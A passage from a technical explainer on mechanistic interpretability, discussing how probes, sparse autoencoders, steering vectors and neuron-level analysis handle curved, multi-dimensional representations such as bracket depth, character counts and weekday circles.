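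A fixed steering vector that adds one at count 0 can subtract one at count 4. The step from count 0 to count 1 is (−0.29, 0.71). Adding it to count 4, at (−1, 0), gives (−1.29, 0.71), which is closest in angle to count 3.

An SAE has to rebuild the same points from features with non-negative strengths. Four features are enough, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but count 1 then needs two of them, each at strength 0.71. With eight features, each count needs only one, at strength 1. A common training penalty grows with total strength, so it is lower with eight features (1 instead of 1.41 for count 1). The SAE then rebuilds the circle perfectly, but no single feature shows that the points form a circle.

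### What each tool would show under the four views

| View | Linear probe | SAE | Adding one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude code | Reads the depth at a given length | One feature, whose strength gives the depth | Changes the depth by an amount that depends on length |
| Curve | Reads the position along the curve's axis, if it has one | Several features, each for a range of depths | Makes the right step from only some depths |
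| Lookup | Reads the address, and the bracket type after the lookup | Separate features at the opening bracket and at the current token | Changes the address or the answer |
| Slot code | Reads the depth and the type at each level | One feature per level and type, or one per whole stack | Changes one level |

The one-dimensional assumption suits the magnitude code, but the effect of steering depends on token position. A head that averages over the string writes the depth divided by the number of tokens so far, so adding 0.1 along the direction it writes to raises the represented depth by one level at token 10 and by 100 levels at token 1,000.

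A probe can do better on an open curve such as Haiku's helix than on the circle, because it can read the position along the axis.

Under the third view, the link between two tokens is what matters. Suppose a head compares addresses, which are −1 for depth 1 and +1 for depth 2. The attention score is the product of the current token's address and the earlier token's, so it is +1 if the depths match and −1 if they don't. Either address can be part of a match, so one token's vector is not enough to tell whether there is one.

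An SAE might find a feature for "opening square bracket" at the earlier token and another for "a closing square bracket comes next" at the current one. Both descriptions would be correct, but an SAE could find the same two features in a model that read the bracket type from a stored stack instead of looking it up at the earlier token. Steering with the second feature would change the prediction without involving the lookup.

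One-dimensional features can represent the slot code, because "level 2 holds a square bracket" can be a single direction. For two bracket types and four levels, an SAE needs eight such features, with up to four active at once. But there are only 30 non-empty stacks of up to four levels, and an SAE with one feature for each stack would need only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty could therefore favour features for whole stacks over features for the slots that the model uses.

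A good depth probe also can't distinguish a slot code from a magnitude code. In the worked example from the fourth view, an occupied level 1 adds (0.6, 0.8) and an occupied level 2 adds (−0.8, 0.6). A probe whose weights are the sum of these vectors, (−0.2, 1.4), outputs exactly 0, 1 and 2 for empty, one-bracket and two-bracket stacks. Adding half the probe's vector, (−0.1, 0.7), to the empty stack's vector changes the probe's output to 1, the same as for one open bracket. But the read-outs for level 1 and level 2 are both 0.5, so the steered vector represents half a bracket at each of two levels, which no real string produces.

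### Features that don't split into single directions

Any two unrelated features span a plane, so a plane of activations isn't necessarily a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues made the first systematic case that some features are irreducibly multi-dimensional, using a definition that excludes combinations of unrelated features.

They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs. It is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it meets at least one of these conditions:

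1. The numbers split into two sets that are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
2. The feature is a mixture of two parts that are never active together, and one part needs fewer dimensions. An example is "breed of dog", if every breed has its own direction.

A circle of evenly spread points meets neither condition. Each horizontal position allows only two vertical positions, so the two coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change that. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two points, so no large part of the circle lies on a single line.

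Real data rarely meets these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close to independent a rotation can make the two coordinates, and what share of the points fits in a narrow straight band.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2 they found circles for days of the week, months and years of the 20th century. Those groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the combined measure. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months.

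When asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is", Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly for days and 143 of 144 for months, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can represent days and months in a circle without being able to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use the circle by moving the activation for one day to the position of another and replacing everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the results implied that the model uses the point's angle to determine the day.

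The days of the week are only seven points, so they don't show whether the model represents the week as a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues tested this with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and Mistral's activations moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively.

The evidence is strong for these few concepts, but Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and couldn't tell whether such examples are rare or their method missed them. The definition also covers only the statistical distribution of the values, so showing whether the model uses them together requires an intervention.

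### How a curve can use up an SAE's capacity

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes how curves could prevent SAEs with more features from finding rarer concepts.

To represent a point on a circle between two neighbouring features, an SAE has to use both, and their strengths add up to more than 1. At the midpoint the total is 1.41 with four features, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Adding features keeps reducing the sparsity penalty, but by less each time. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of features represented the circle.

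A small improvement on a common concept can reduce an SAE's average loss more than a large improvement on a rare one. Suppose a curve is active on 10% of tokens, and one more feature lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.01. The average loss falls by 0.001. If a concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens and the loss for missing it is 1, a feature for that concept can lower the average by at most 0.0001. The SAE therefore reaches a lower loss by using the extra feature to divide the curve more finely than by using it to represent the rare concept.

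Whether this continues as the SAE grows depends on how quickly concepts become rarer and how quickly extra features reduce the loss on a curve. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a curve with n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller and all concepts are curves of this kind, the number grows only in proportion to the SAE's size raised to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many concepts.

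A single concept represented as a curve can limit how many concepts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. In a simulation where the most common concept was a curve and all the others were simple directions, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs have this problem, since neither rate is known. One of their results suggests that real SAEs may not. When the points varied in distance from the origin as well as in angle, the SAEs didn't divide the curve finely, and the loss soon stopped falling. The points on the circles that Engels and colleagues found also vary in this way, and the shapes are closer to cones, with one direction for how strongly the day or month is present.

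Gurnee and colleagues found ten character-count features in their main dictionary and the same family in dictionaries of other sizes, with some features splitting further by line width. The character-count curve, at least, doesn't seem to have used much of the dictionaries' capacity. Nesting depth should use even less, because depths from 0 to 10 are at most 11 points.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

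In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examine how SAEs divide up curves in practice. They assume that an activation is a sum of points, one from the curve or surface of each active concept. The usual hypothesis is the special case in which every curve is a straight ray.

An SAE can represent such a curve in two ways. In **capture**, the same small group of features, no more than the curve has dimensions, reconstructs every point. In **tiling**, each feature covers only part of the curve.

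If the eight-count circle is centred at (1, 1), neither coordinate is ever negative, so two features can represent the circle, one for each coordinate. Both are active at most counts, and their strengths together give the position. Eight features can also represent the circle, with one active at each count.

Bhalla and colleagues call tiling **shattering** when the sets of active features hardly overlap from one part of the curve to another, and **dilution** when the sets overlap a lot but no small group of features accounts for the whole curve.

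An ideal sparse decoder provably achieves capture if some group of k features spans the curve's k dimensions, the reconstruction error is small, and the cosine between any two features is below 1/(2k − 1). For a six-dimensional curve like Haiku's, the limit is 1/11, so any two features must be within about 5 degrees of perpendicular. Neighbouring tiles on a curve usually point in similar directions, so an SAE that has begun to tile may no longer meet the cosine condition.

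Bhalla and colleagues tested this on 48 artificial shapes, including circles, helices and spheres, in a space of 128 dimensions. The SAE captured the shapes best when it used about four features at a time. With fewer, it broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, it used many redundant features for each point.

In a test on a real model, researchers trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained at least 85% of the variance. For concepts such as temperature, age, colour and day of the week, they added features one at a time and measured how well each group reconstructed the concept's curve. The fit kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the curve's number of dimensions. None of the designs captured the curves compactly, and the typical result was dilution, where a curve is spread across many features.

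Most of the SAEs learned some year features for the last digit, which are active every ten years, and others for the decade. None of these features represents "the year" by itself, so a researcher who looked at only one would misunderstand what the model represents.

Dilution could explain some known problems with SAEs. Two training runs can cover the same curve with features at different places, so the features don't match even though both sets are valid. Steering with one feature can push the activation off the curve, because that feature's direction is right for only one part of it. When Bhalla and colleagues instead moved activations between the average points for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

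### Finding groups from what fires together

Researchers can still recover the curve from a diluted SAE if they can find which features belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions, but this can fail. In the four-feature solution for the circle, the features are at right angles or opposite each other, so grouping by similarity would put each one in its own group.

Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let s be +1 for an active feature and −1 for an inactive one. The model gives each combination of active features a probability proportional to

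exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The term hᵢ accounts for how common feature i is by itself. The coupling Jᵢⱼ captures the association that remains between features i and j after accounting for how common each is and for all the other features, so two features don't get a strong coupling just because both are common.

Couplings are positive between features that capture a curve together, because they are active at the same time, and negative between features that shatter it, because one excludes another. Dilution gives a mixture of both. A strong coupling of either sign is therefore evidence that two features belong to the same curve.

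In a small comparison of five measures, using three features for each of three known concepts, couplings and a simpler measure of how often features fire together separated the concepts most clearly. Similarity of direction separated them less clearly. When applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a curve for how uncertain a scientific measurement is, which the researchers hadn't been looking for.

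Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround because features with several roles blur the groups. Brackets would add another difficulty. In a slot code, level 2 can be occupied only if level 1 is, so features for the two levels would fire together even if the model stores them in separate directions. A group would then show that the levels belong to one stack, but not that they lie on a curve.

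### How much of the linear hypothesis survives

None of this requires giving up on linear methods. An early version of Engels and colleagues' paper led to a debate about what "linear" means, which produced the two-part statement of the hypothesis. Gurnee and colleagues adopt a reading from a 2024 note by their co-author Chris Olah, in which every feature has a magnitude. Under this reading, a simple feature is a ray from the origin, and a curved feature is a curve together with all its scaled copies, which shrink towards the origin. Features still add up, and each still lies in a subspace with few dimensions, but that subspace no longer has to be one-dimensional.

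Many existing experiments remain valid under this broader reading. Researchers can still fit a probe with several outputs, delete a subspace, or replace the part of an activation that lies in it.

SAE-type features are also useful for finding curves. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking with only probes and activation patching, to test whether they needed features. They made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities, such as a combination of the current position and the line width. From the features, they learned which quantities the model kept separate.

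"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" describes a "complexity tax" on interpretation, since one-dimensional features break a simple mechanism into many small pieces. If researchers know the underlying variable, they can avoid much of this complexity by describing the curve along which the model represents it.

SAE features can together preserve the shape of a count's representation even when each captures only a piece of it. Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech took the SAE features that varied most with the character count in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and projected the models' average activations onto the space those features span. The projected curve nearly coincided with the original. The 20 most sensitive features peaked at counts spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 149. But automatically generated descriptions of these features often left out their role in counting, which is easy to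 miss when looking at a single feature's most active examples.

An SAE can also find a more stable plane than a probe does. Engels and colleagues fitted one circle to the weekday plane from an SAE at layer 8 of Mistral, and another directly to the activations. When they used these circles to change the day at layer 8, the new day's score exceeded the original's by 2.01 points with the SAE's plane and by 2.58 with the directly fitted circle. At layer 6, the difference was still 2.32 points with the SAE's plane, but the directly fitted circle had almost no effect.

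One dimension may be enough for bracket depth, as it is in the nested-list circuit and perhaps in the general language models that Bassi and Tomar studied.

### Single neurons as the unit of analysis

In late 2026 several groups argued for going back to analyzing the model's own neurons, the units in its feed-forward layers. Most researchers had stopped analyzing neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

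*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of them have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included.

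Two studies from November support parts of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to produce the same output, "John", in two unrelated contexts, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about the password cracker John the Ripper.

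How sparse a large model is depends on whether sparsity is measured by the share or the number of neurons it needs on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold.

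Even if every neuron had a single clear function, writing a curve would still require several neurons. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. It can therefore move the residual stream only along a line. To write a curve that spans six dimensions, a feed-forward layer needs at least six neurons with different output vectors.

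A neuron that is active between 35 and 55 characters would count as clean, and it would also cover one segment of a curve. The same could be true of nesting depth if one neuron responded to depths above 1 and another to depths above 2. Clean neurons and curves are therefore compatible descriptions. Matthew Kowal, Thomas McGrath and Owen Lewis worked on both *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and the study of concept manifolds with Bhalla.

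Neurons help with choosing between learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which are like SAEs but learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In late layers, features that match a single neuron account for over half of all activations. The other features vary more from one training run to the next and agree less with what the layer computes. But neurons are worse than transcoder features at picking out very specific concepts. Transcoder features picked out about three quarters of a set of two-word phrases, while neurons picked out almost none.

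This approach has two gaps when applied to nested structure. First, features that match neurons are rare in early layers, but attention heads in the first two layers build most of Haiku's counting curve. Second, neurons can't move information between tokens, so a list of neurons, however clear each one is, leaves out the step in a lookup that connects one token to another.

### Five remedies and what they require

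| Remedy | What researchers need to know in advance | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Group features that fire together | Nothing about the variable | Depends on the SAE, and someone must interpret the groups |
| Fit a known variable | The variable and its value at every token | Can miss a variable that nobody thought of |
| Steer along the curve | The average activation for each value | Needs enough values to follow the bends |
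| Intervene on attention links | Which earlier token should matter | Doesn't show how the head finds that token |
| Train with sparse weights | A task with a measurable score | Explains the new model, and not necessarily existing ones |

Of the first four methods, only grouping can discover an unknown variable. This matters less for brackets, because a short program can calculate the depth, the stack and the matching bracket at every token, so fitting known variables is the natural starting point. Line breaking still gives reason for caution, because a model might represent depth relative to some other quantity, such as the length of the string.

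Steering along a curve requires only a small change to the usual method. Researchers replace the average activation for the current value with the average for the new value, as in the line-breaking experiments, instead of adding the same vector everywhere. To move gradually, they can pass through the averages in between. On the eight-count circle, this keeps the vector's length at or above 0.92, whereas a straight path across 90 degrees lets it fall to 0.71. Depth takes only whole-number values, so bracket experiments usually need only a jump between averages.

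None of these changes helps if the model looks up the open bracket. Researchers then have to mask attention to that bracket and, for comparison, to other brackets, as Sharma and colleagues did. This requires no assumption about the shape of any feature, but researchers must know which token is the right one. That is easy in code, but ordinary sentences need an annotated parse tree. To learn how the head finds the token, researchers must also change the queries and keys.

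Training a model with sparse weights makes both its features and the connections between them easier to follow. Researchers don't need to list the variables in advance, although they do need a specific task to isolate a circuit. The method requires training a new, weaker model, and this training may favour one-dimensional codes.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to study the residual stream with tools that recover whole subspaces, examine feed-forward layers more or less directly, and break attention weights into simpler parts. This division suits nesting well because the depth code is in the residual stream and the lookup is in attention.

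Researchers could test such tools on the slot code in Pythia-1B, because Ji and colleagues have shown that deleting its 24 directions damages bracket matching. They could train an SAE on the same layer, group its features without using bracket labels, and measure how much of those 24 dimensions the groups recover. They could then delete each group and check whether this damages the model's ability to close brackets in the same way.
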